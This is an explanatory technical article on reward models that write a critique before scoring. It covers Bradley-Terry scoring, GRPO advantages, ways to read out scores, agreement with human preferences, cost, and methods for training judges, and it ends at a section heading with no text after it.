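# Reward models that write a critique before they score: how well they match human preferences for code and visual outputs

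## Background: reward models and how their agreement with people is measured

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of another AI model. Developers use the results to train that model or to pick its best output. Most reward models return only a number, but some first write a critique of the output and then give a score or name a winner. Developers apply both kinds to prose, code, web pages, images and video. A common test of either kind is how often it picks the same output as people do.

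Training needs such a stand-in because nobody can write a formula for a readable function or a good-looking web page, though most people can choose between two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the technique to such problems, where the goal is hard to specify and preferences are hard to put into words. Human votes are also slow to collect. The model being trained, called the policy, produces new outputs at every step, and a run can include thousands or millions of batches. Developers therefore collect a limited set of votes, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the policy's outputs from then on.

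### From votes to scores

The raw material is a set of comparisons: a person sees a prompt and two outputs and picks one. To turn these choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden strength and that votes reflect the strengths with some noise. If the two outputs have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

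where σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split. A score gap of 1.0 predicts that people prefer the higher-scored output 73% of the time, and a gap of 2.0 predicts 88%. Only the gap counts. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7.3 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it.

A scalar reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which reads the model's internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment) and returns one number. In training it scores the chosen and the rejected output separately, and the optimiser adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

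L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen output scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the chosen output scores 1.0 lower. The votes that the model gets wrong therefore affect its training most. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use this loss to train their image reward model in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*.

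The Bradley-Terry formula makes strong assumptions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number captures them, that only the difference in scores matters, and that it makes no difference who is voting. Real votes often break these rules, the guide adds. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested transitivity in *TASTE* by having two panels of five professional designers compare graphic designs from four image generators. On 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, the majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Random voting would have produced a cycle on 21% of prompts, so the designers did share a weak ordering, though their individual votes were noisy. It is therefore sensible to treat the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation, as *From Approximation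 to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, does. That text recommends checking a reward model against comparisons it has not seen, along with its calibration and downstream effects, instead of reading its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

### Judges that write first

A generative reward model gives its score or verdict as generated text. The simplest kind needs no training. A developer prompts an existing language model, or a vision-language model if the outputs are images, with instructions, the original request and the two candidates. Lambert reprints an early and much-copied template written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this template, the model acting as judge must compare the two answers, write a short explanation and finish with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code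 Evaluation*, gave their code judges nearly the same instructions but left out the tie option.

Training needs a numerical score, and there are several ways to get one from such text. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for instance, uses the probability that the model assigns to the verdict letter. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes hybrid models that write a critique and return a scalar alongside it.

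A reasoning judge writes a critique or a chain of thought before its verdict, while a direct judge gives the verdict straight away. The same language model can do either, depending on the prompt, so researchers can test what the writing contributes while holding the model fixed. The writing could plausibly contribute something because language models generate text one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, so a critique becomes part of the input from which the model computes its verdict. If the critique notes that a button in a web page does nothing when clicked, the verdict can take that into account. A mistaken observation can likewise make the verdict worse. Su and colleagues report a related hypothesis from earlier work, that judging in words makes better use of the reasoning ability the underlying model already has.

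Judges also differ in how many outputs they evaluate at once. A pointwise judge, such as a scalar reward model, scores a single output. A pairwise judge is given two outputs for the same prompt and chooses between them, as in the MT-Bench template.

### What the reward is for

Using a reward model to select outputs takes less compute than using it to train the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy samples n outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With a pairwise judge, the developer has to run a series of comparisons to pick a single winner.

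Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, by making well-rewarded outputs more likely and poorly rewarded ones less so. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of outputs to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each reward r_i with the rest of the group. In the form that *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives, the result is

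advantage_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four outputs receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.9, so the advantages are roughly −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6. The update then raises the probability of the fourth output and lowers that of the first two, while the third output's reward contributes nothing to the update. Older methods train a second large network to estimate the reward of an average output. GRPO avoids that extra computation by using the group mean. Most set-ups also penalize the policy for drifting too far from the model it started as.

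Here, as in the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. But if the judge gives all four outputs the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy gets no training signal from the group. *OR Else* (2026), which compares loss functions for this kind of training, notes that the quality of the estimate depends on group size and on how varied the rewards are. This is particularly relevant to written judgments, because a judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will produce many ties.

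### Counting agreement

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the output that people picked. With two outputs and no ties allowed, random guessing averages 50%, so a judge at 60% is only ten points better than chance.

Many pairwise judges favour whichever output comes first (or second) in the prompt. Researchers check for this by showing each pair twice, with the outputs swapped the second time. Mittal and colleagues point out that scalar reward models don't have this problem, since they score each output without seeing the other. For pairwise judges, the reported agreement depends heavily on how researchers treat pairs where the verdict flips. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, picks the same output both times on 60 of them, and agrees with people on 42 of those 60. Its agreement is 70% if researchers drop the flipped pairs and 42% if they count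 them as errors.

| Treatment of the 40 flipped pairs | Accuracy | Score of a coin-tossing judge |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 42 of 60, or 70% | 50% |
| Count each as half right | 62 of 100, or 62% | 50% |
| Count them as errors | 42 of 100, or 42% | 25% |

The first row is position-consistent accuracy, which Mittal and colleagues report alongside overall accuracy. It measures how accurate the judge is when it makes the same choice in both orders, but not how often it does so. Zhu and colleagues use the half-credit rule, which gives the same result as averaging ordinary preference accuracy over the two orders. Under the strict rule in the last row, a judge can score below 50% and still be better than chance.

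Allowing ties also changes how accuracy should be read. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines a preference as one of three values: for the first output, for the second, or indifferent. A judge that guesses evenly among three answers is right 33% of the time, so 55% on a three-way test is a better result than 55% on a two-way one. The 33% is only a rough baseline, though. If people rate a fifth of the pairs as ties, a judge that never predicts a tie gets 40% by choosing at random between the two outputs, and can't exceed 80% even if it gets every other pair right. Many benchmarks avoid this issue by removing ties beforehand, as Mittal and colleagues did.

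### The human ceiling

People disagree with one another, which limits how high a judge can score. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. If 70% of that population prefers the same output in every pair of a benchmark, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will score 70% against single votes. No judge can do better without knowing who cast each vote, so a score of 68% would be close to the maximum. For the same reason, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes the model that always picks the majority's choice as its best possible single reward model.

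Two people drawn at random from this population agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is less often than the judge agrees with one person. Because a judge can agree with individual voters more often than they agree with each other, anyone who claims that a model has reached "human-level agreement" needs to specify which comparison they are using.

Mittal and colleagues measured something close to the first ceiling for code. They had annotators vote on pairs that a developer had already judged while working. The majority vote matched the developer's choice on 83.3% of code completions, 66.7% of requested edits and 70.0% of chat answers. Each figure is based on 30 examples, so the margin of error is about 15 points either way.

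For graphic design, Zhu and colleagues calculate that a single designer sides with the majority of the five-person panel 74.1% of the time. They offer a second ceiling of 76.7%, for a judge that is always right when at least four designers agree and guesses when they split three to two, as they did on 46.6% of pairs. The 74.1% figure somewhat overstates human agreement, because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. Leaving that vote out and giving half credit when the other four tie lowers the figure to about 60%, compared with 50% for random voting.

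The vote counts also show that a judge can reach a higher accuracy when a benchmark keeps only pairs on which people agree. Across all the design pairs, a judge that always names the majority's choice would match 74.1% of individual votes. Without the three-to-two splits it would match 86%, and on the unanimous pairs, 17.3% of the total, it would match every vote. The same judge scores higher because filtering removes pairs on which even the majority's choice contradicts two of the five voters. Benchmark builders have a good reason to filter, since a label that a different panel might have reversed is a poor test. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) collected three judgments for each comparison and excluded comparisons where all three differed or where the majority saw no difference. But the highest possible accuracy is lower on raw votes than on a filtered benchmark, so comparing accuracies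 from the two makes the judge scored on raw votes look worse than it is.

The ceiling depends on the choice of voters as well. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons, each rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two groups disagreed on a substantial share of individual pairs, but their votes produced the same ranking of the six models. Groups can therefore agree on which model is best on average and still disagree considerably about individual outputs, which are what a reward model has to score.

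### Preference and correctness

None of these measures establishes that the preferred output is correct. Code is often checked separately with automated tests, but the test results can disagree with human judgements. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for the inconsistency of human reviewers. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may be different for current ones.

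The maintainers rejected some of those patches because they did not fix the problem or because they broke something the tests did not cover. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions, so a developer may reject code that passes every test. The maintainers' standards also varied. When METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

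## How a written judgment becomes a reward

A reasoning judge writes a critique, but GRPO requires a numerical reward for every output. The developer first gives the judge the original request, the output to assess and any evidence about it, such as test results or a screenshot of the rendered page. The judge then writes its critique, and a readout step turns the text into a score or a verdict. The readout can't supply information that was missing from the input, so if the judge receives a web page's code but no screenshot, the score depends on a guess about the layout.

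The readout can take several forms. The choice affects the reward even when the model and the critique stay the same.

### A reward head that reads the critique

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) keeps the scalar reward model but adds a written critique before the score. The model is one network with two output layers. The language layer writes a critique of a single output, and then the reward head computes a score from the prompt, the output and the critique. The scores are continuous, so ties are rare, and the developer doesn't have to extract them from the text. But the method doesn't force the score to agree with the critique, so a reader can't check the score by reading the critique.

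Training began with critiques from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to imitate those critiques. Each fine-tuned model then wrote its own critiques of the training outputs, and the team trained the reward head on these instead of the originals. The loss is

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · L_critique

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that each score also depends on a critique. The second term, weighted by λ, preserves the model's ability to write critiques.

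Training the head on the larger model's critiques instead of the model's own lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with a known winner, by 5.60 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 points for the 70-billion one. The head had learned from better critiques than it would receive in use. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on training multimodal models from human preferences, nevertheless trains its scoring head on ground-truth critiques and switches to the model's own only at inference. The ground-truth critiques started as annotators' brief notes, which the project expanded because the short versions brought little improvement as training targets.

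Ankner and colleagues' reward models, which write their own critiques before scoring, beat ordinary scalar reward models on RewardBench by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. The gains were smaller in best-of-n selection, where using the critique-writing models to choose among 16 chat answers raised the win rate by 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively.

Part of these gains may come from extra information in the critiques rather than from the act of writing them. Llama-3.1-405B supplied the preference labels for both kinds of model, but only the critique-writing models also learned from its critiques. In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) tried critiques without a stronger teacher. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write critiques with no special training, then trained a Bradley-Terry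 model that took them as input. Accuracy changed by −0.1 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, +0.9 on instruction following and +0.9 on mathematics. Adding critiques to the reward model's input therefore isn't enough by itself, and the critiques have to contain something that the scorer would otherwise miss.

### The probability of a verdict

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did without a reward head. Their model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes a critique, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of the first answer:

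score = p(Yes | problem, solution, critique)

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the printed text shows only the token that the software picked. Two models that give "Yes" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 will usually print the same word, but reading the probability preserves the difference between them.

In one example, a family replaces cable television with streaming. Two of the services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for taking both, but the proposed solution includes the cost of only one. A scalar verifier scored this wrong solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote out the steps and found the mistake, and its average score over several critiques was 0.0015.

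The paper's best-known result is on grade-school mathematics, where using the critique-writing verifier to select solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Much of such a rise can come from having many solutions to choose from. On college mathematics, a single solution was right 47.6% of the time. Choosing among 32 solutions raised this to 53.0% with a scalar verifier and 56.1% with the critique-writing one, so the critiques account for 3.1 of the 8.5 points gained. Across four sets of mathematics questions, the critique-writing verifier beat the scalar one by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

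Zhang and colleagues also trained a direct version, which gives the probability of Yes without writing a critique first. It performed about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, so most of the benefit came from the critique rather than from using the probability of Yes as the score. However, all these tasks have right and wrong answers, so a critique can show that an answer is wrong by finding an arithmetic error, but it can't establish in the same way which of two page layouts people will prefer.

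A verifier can provide a usable reward without writing a critique first. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a verifier's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning. The verifier compares answers with a reference, and its training data contains no written rationales.

Some commercial services don't return the token probabilities this readout needs, so a developer has to sample the verdict repeatedly and count how often the model says Yes. A model may also finish its critique without writing Yes or No. Feng, He and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for the critique in one turn and "Is this response good?" in the next. The software then reads the probability that the reply would start with Yes, without generating the reply.

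### A written score and its expected value

Many prompted judges end with a whole number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ask theirs for an integer from 0 to 9. Such a scale is convenient because each score is normally a single token. To make the reward more discriminating, they use the expected score instead of the printed one:

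s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x runs over the possible scores, and p(x) is the probability that the judge gives to each, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that, after one critique, the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3. The expected score is

0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

If the developer keeps only the most likely score, the reward is 7. Suppose the judge gives another output a 6 with probability 0.4, a 7 with probability 0.5 and an 8 with probability 0.1. Its most likely score is also 7, so the two outputs tie. But its expected score is 6.7, which is 0.4 lower than the first output's, and that gap is enough for GRPO to distinguish them.

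*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measures how often such ties occur. On RewardBench, with scores from 1 to 9 and no critique, keeping only the most likely score produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The expected score picked the right answer in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama's. It was also more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and test set.

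A longer scale is not a good substitute. When Wang and colleagues let the judges score from 1 to 99, the tie rate under the top-score rule rose to 20% for GPT-4o and fell only to 24% for Llama. This is likely because models tend to output a few round numbers. Rounding the expected score to the nearest integer worked much better on the longer scale, leaving ties on 3% of GPT-4o's pairs and 7% of Llama's.

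GRPO can also exaggerate small differences between expected scores. Rewards of 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 and 7.04 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Printed scores would have tied at 7 and produced no update. The results on tied pairs suggest that small differences are informative on average, but any individual difference may be noise.

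Malformed answers are another problem for written scores. Before reinforcement learning, the judges that Liu and colleagues trained produced unusable text, such as endless repetition, 5% to 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combines verdicts from many judges, tries four levels of parsing on each answer and records the verdict as missing if they all fail.

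A benchmark with thousands of pairs can safely skip an item that the judge fails to score, but in GRPO a missing score leaves an output in the group without a reward. If failures are independent, a 5% failure rate affects about a third of groups of eight, and a 10% rate affects more than half. The developer can ask the judge again, which uses more compute, or drop the output from the group. Assigning a reward of zero is riskier because it penalizes the policy for the judge's mistake.

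### Averaging over critiques

The expected score reflects the judge's uncertainty after it has written a particular critique. But the judge samples its critiques, so a second one might mention different things. If a second critique of the first output in the example mentions a serious bug, and the judge then gives scores of 4 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each, the expected score falls from 7.1 to 4.5.

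Statisticians would treat the critique as a hidden variable, something that affects the result but is of no interest in itself. The reward should then be the average over all the critiques that the judge might write, each weighted by its probability. No one can list them all, so the developer samples K critiques and averages their scores:

reward ≈ (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K

With the two critiques above, the reward is (7.1 + 4.5) / 2 = 5.8. A developer who sampled one critique and kept the most probable score would have recorded a 7 after the first, or a 4 or 5 after the second. In this example, 82% of the variance in the score comes from the difference between the critiques, which the expected score from a single critique doesn't capture. The other 18% comes from the spread of probabilities after each critique.

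Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that critiques hide uncertainty in this way. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 0.103 without a critique and 0.039 with one. For Llama, the averages were 0.101 and 0.060. Once the judge has written a critique, that text mostly determines the score, so using the expected score helps less. It improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 4.0 points without a critique and 2.3 with one, and Llama's by 7.1 and 3.1. The experiment used one critique per judgment, so it doesn't show how much of the lost information averaging over several critiques would recover.

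Averaging over several critiques has had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues averaged the probability of Yes over 32 critiques, and two were enough to beat a single critique on grade-school mathematics. Ankner and colleagues averaged over up to 16 critiques, which did not improve best-of-n selection and improved accuracy only on reasoning questions. The gain on reasoning questions was at most 0.70 points for their smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. The smaller model gained consistently only on reasoning questions with answers of one or two sentences, and on longer answers its accuracy declined after eight critiques.

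*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a 27-billion-parameter judge from DeepSeek that writes its own principles and critiques before scoring. Adding up the scores from 32 samples, which ranks outputs the same way as averaging them, raised its overall result on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 71.0. The result rose further, to 72.8, when a second model, trained to recognise sound critiques, chose which samples to count. On the benchmark of human votes, the three scores were 64.7, 65.3 and 67.2.

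There is a statistical reason for these modest gains. If each critique's score has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two critiques have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging over eight critiques reduces the variance to 56% of its original value, and no number of critiques can reduce it below 50%. Averaging reduces random sampling error but doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time, such as overlooking a broken button that the screenshot doesn't show.

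Even different models share many errors. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measures human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. In one comparison, a majority vote of eight judges scored 47.87 and the best single judge scored 48.14. In another, the vote scored 50.43 and the best single judge scored 50.32. A small judge trained on human preferences did better than the vote. Several critiques from one model probably share even more errors than judgments from eight different models.

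### Pairwise verdicts and win rates

To train a policy with a pairwise judge, the developer has to convert its verdicts into one number per output. Liu and colleagues use the win rate within the group that the policy wrote for the same prompt:

reward_i = (number of other outputs that output i beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. In a group of eight, an output that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or 0.71.

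If every comparison has one winner, the rewards in a group always average 0.5. The win rate therefore measures only relative quality, and the best of eight bad web pages can earn the maximum reward of 1. The win rate also cannot show whether the policy is improving, so Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy's outputs with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o. A pairwise judge without a tie option also has to choose between practically identical outputs, and GRPO then trains the policy on those arbitrary choices.

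A verdict in words is as coarse as a printed score, and probabilities can help here too. *Joint Consistency* (2026), a method for choosing among several solutions, takes the judge's probability that one solution is better than another and averages it over sampled responses. A developer could compute a finer win rate by adding up such probabilities instead of whole wins.

Probabilities are especially useful when a verdict depends on the order of the outputs. Suppose the judge gives output A a probability of 0.9 of being better when A comes first, and 0.4 when A comes second. The two printed verdicts cancel out, but the average probability, 0.65, still favours A. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write a critique before judging and allowed it to declare a tie. Combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

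These conflicts are common when outputs are similar, as they usually are in reinforcement learning. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 judges compare all 15 pairs in both orders. The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 25% when all six came from the same model. In the same-model set, about four of its 30 verdicts per question would have to change to form a consistent ranking.

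The team suspected that the judges were applying different criteria to different pairs, so they had a judge write one rubric for each question and reuse it for every comparison. This reduced order conflicts by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%, but most of the inconsistency remained.

A model's pairwise verdicts often disagree with its own pointwise scores. Feng, Wang and colleagues checked how often the answer with the higher pointwise score also won the pairwise comparison. GPT-5-Chat had the best match of the 13 judges, at 77.7% when the answers came from different models and 41.5% when they came from the same model. Tied scores may explain part of the mismatch, since similar answers often get the same score. Even so, a developer who switches between the two formats will likely train the policy on a noticeably different reward.

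Later work also made written verdicts look less promising than they had in the 2024 papers. Feng, He and colleagues trained judges to write a critique and then print the winner, and found them substantially less accurate than ordinary Bradley-Terry models. One such judge, with 7 billion parameters, scored 64.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction following and 53.7% on mathematics. Their own method, which reads the probability the model assigns to "Yes" and trains on a version of the Bradley-Terry objective, scored 70.4%, 61.4% and 85.4% from the same starting model.

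The readout explains only part of that difference, and how a judge learns to write its critiques evidently matters as much. When the team removed one weighting term from a smaller model's training objective but kept the readout, accuracy on mathematics fell from 81.6% to 62.1%, well below the 77.2% of a plain scalar model.

### Adding up a rubric

A rubric divides the judgment into separate criteria. The judge comments on each one and gives it a score, and the developer adds the scores up, usually with weights:

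reward = w_1 · s_1 + w_2 · s_2 + … + w_n · s_n

Suppose a user asks for a web page with a sign-up form. The rubric gives 3 points if the page loads, 3 if the form submits, and 1 each for fitting a phone screen, using the requested colours and having readable text. An attractive page with a broken form gets 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 points. A page with a working form that fails all the visual criteria also gets 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6, although most people would prefer one to the other.

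Adding up the points for each criterion makes the reasons for a score easy to inspect, but it also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. To prevent this, a developer can make an essential criterion a condition, so that a page with a broken form gets zero regardless of its other points. If "clean layout" and "good spacing" are separate criteria, the rubric counts nearly the same quality twice. Yes-or-no criteria also produce many ties, which the developer can reduce by adding up the model's probability of answering Yes on each criterion instead of whole points.

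Criteria can help a judge even when it doesn't add up a score for each one. Liu and colleagues had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, write a rubric for each instruction and gave it to a direct judge, which returned a single score. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b's own scores rose from 41.73 to 60.90. For a judge already fine-tuned on those scores, agreement rose only from 87.82 to 89.72. Because gpt-oss-120b wrote both the rubrics and the scores, the larger gain may partly reflect access to that model's standards, and it is weak evidence of agreement with people.

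### What the judging costs

Unlike a scalar reward model, a reasoning judge has to generate text, and longer critiques take more compute. Liu and colleagues trained judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. The critiques averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high.

For n outputs, pointwise judging takes n calls, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, or n(n − 1) if each pair is judged in both orders. The table gives the totals for a group of eight, assuming every critique has 982 tokens.

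| Method | Judge calls | Critique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one critique per output | 8 | 7,900 |
| Pairwise, one order | 28 | 27,500 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 56 | 55,000 |
| Pointwise, 32 critiques per output | 256 | 251,000 |

Pairwise prompts are also longer, since each contains two outputs. Comparing every pair of eight outputs in both orders takes 56 calls, enough to score each output seven times with pointwise critiques and average the results. The gap widens as groups grow. For 16 outputs, pointwise scoring needs 16 calls, while pairwise comparison needs 120 in one order or 240 in both.

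Some ways of using a pairwise judge need fewer calls. For a group of eight outputs, comparing each one with a fixed reference answer takes eight calls, but outputs that all beat the reference, or all lose to it, will tie unless the developer uses the judge's probabilities. A knockout tournament finds a winner in seven calls, which is enough for best-of-n selection, but it leaves most of the other outputs without a precise rank.

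Even pointwise judging takes a lot of compute when every critique is long. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, and a full run took about 120 hours. Training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so they did not try it at a larger scale.

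## How reward models are trained to write judgments

A preference dataset records which of two outputs a person chose, but rarely why. That is enough to train a scalar reward model, because the Bradley-Terry loss needs only the winner. A reasoning judge also has to write a critique, and the dataset usually has no correct critique to learn from. Developers can train the judge on a stronger model's critiques, or let it write its own and reward those that end in the verdict that matches the person's choice. In 2026 several teams also compared the judge's critiques with reasons that people had written.

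### Copying a stronger judge

The most direct method is distillation, in which a stronger model judges each pair of outputs and the reward model learns to reproduce its text. Developers often discard judgments whose verdict contradicts the human label, a filter known as rejection sampling. The label is then the only check on the critique, although it doesn't show why the person preferred one output.

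*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) started training its judge this way with only 707 examples. The team drew 10,000 pairs from a carefully checked preference dataset, kept the 1,496 that a judge model got wrong at least once in three attempts, and filtered those for variety and correct labels to get the final set. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote a judgment for each pair, and the team shortened the judgments and fine-tuned smaller models on them. On RewardBench, this raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 68.8% to 76.5% and that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 77.4% to 80.0%.

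Those baselines come from asking for a verdict alone. When the team asked the untrained Llama model to reason first, its accuracy fell to 58.8%, so the later gain depended on what the critiques contained and not just on having them. The models did substantially worse when trained on judgments from DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training, or on verdicts with the critiques removed. Longer judgments didn't help either. In a separate test, training on the 1,000 examples with the longest judgments gave 74.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for 1,000 random examples, probably because many of the longest were about code and mathematics.

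Training the judge to imitate more judgments did not help either. When Huang and colleagues trained the Llama model on correct judgments of pairs from HelpSteer2, a larger set of human preferences, it reached 74.8%, slightly less than with the 707 examples alone. Imitation training uses only good examples, so the judge never learns which critiques to avoid.

The team therefore trained a second model to write a justification for a given verdict. When the judge gets a pair right, the second model argues for the wrong verdict, and when the judge gets it wrong, the second model argues for the right one. Each pair then has a good critique and a bad one. The team trained the judge on both with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the good critique relative to the bad one. This raised the Llama model to 83.2%, over eight points more than imitation achieved with the same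 data. But the second model works backwards from the verdict, so its critiques can sound convincing without giving the real reason.

### Rewarding the verdict

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own critiques, and the human label is used only to check the final verdict. The basic reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. According to Feng, He and colleagues, two judges from 2025, RM-R1 and the pairwise version of J1, use this reward. J1 also has a pointwise version, which scores the two outputs separately and earns the reward if the preferred one gets the higher score. That removes order effects, but the judge has to produce a usable score for each output. According to *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles, also learned largely from whether its verdicts were correct.

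The reward in Think-J has three parts:

reward = α · accuracy + β · format + γ · strength

The accuracy term is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The format term is 0 if the judgment has the required layout and −0.5 if it doesn't. The strength term compares the judge's preference strength for the winner, on a scale from 1 to 3, with the strength in the data. The best setting for the 7-billion-parameter model was α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0, so only accuracy and format counted.

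One GRPO step under that setting might use a prompt that asks for the numbers 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. Output A lists them correctly. Output B puts them in a full sentence but places 9.11 ahead of 9.9. The human label is A, and the judge samples four critiques.

| Critique | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is wrong because 9.9 is larger than 9.11 | A | 1 | +0.96 |
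| A is better because it is shorter | A | 1 | +0.96 |
| B is better because it uses a full sentence | B | 0 | −0.58 |
| Long discussion with no verdict in the required form | none | −0.5 | −1.35 |

The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.65, which gives the advantages in the last column. GRPO applies each advantage to every token of the critique, so the update reinforces preferring short answers as much as it reinforces checking the numbers.

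GRPO gets no training signal from a group of critiques that all earn the same reward, and with verdict rewards, such ties become more common as the judge becomes more accurate. If the judge gets a pair right 80% of the time, there is a 17% chance that eight well-formatted critiques will all be right or all be wrong. At 95%, the chance is 66%.

Huang and colleagues trained their judges first on critiques from R1, a stronger model, and then with GRPO. The judges scored 84.1% on RewardBench with Llama and 85.3% with Qwen, while Bradley-Terry models trained from the same starting models on the same preference data scored 83.9% and 77.3%. Without the R1 critiques, the Llama judge reached only 80.8%, so its small advantage over the scalar model depended on learning from R1.

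Removing the format penalty lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 11.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. The strength term, with a weight of 0.2, raised accuracy by one point for the larger model but lowered it by 0.8 points for the smaller one.

Writing a critique may also make a judge less sensitive to bad training labels. The team split another preference dataset, HH-RLHF, into four groups by estimated label quality and trained judges on each. On the two cleaner groups, the Bradley-Terry model matched or beat the reasoning judge. On the two noisier groups, its accuracy dropped sharply, even below chance, while the reasoning judge's accuracy remained fairly stable.

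Other tests of verdict rewards are less favourable. Feng, He and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 on their own test sets, where it scored 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction following and 55.0% on mathematics. Further training on their data raised the mathematics score to 55.9% and left the other two unchanged.

Model size seems to matter a great deal for judges that write critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared many judges on seven benchmarks. RM-R1 averaged 57.6% with 7 billion parameters, while a scalar model with 8 billion averaged 68.7%. With 32 billion, RM-R1 reached 70.4%, close to the 71.8% of a scalar model more than twice its size. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a judge must already reason fairly well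 before rewarding its verdicts can improve its critiques.

### Training the critique and the rating separately

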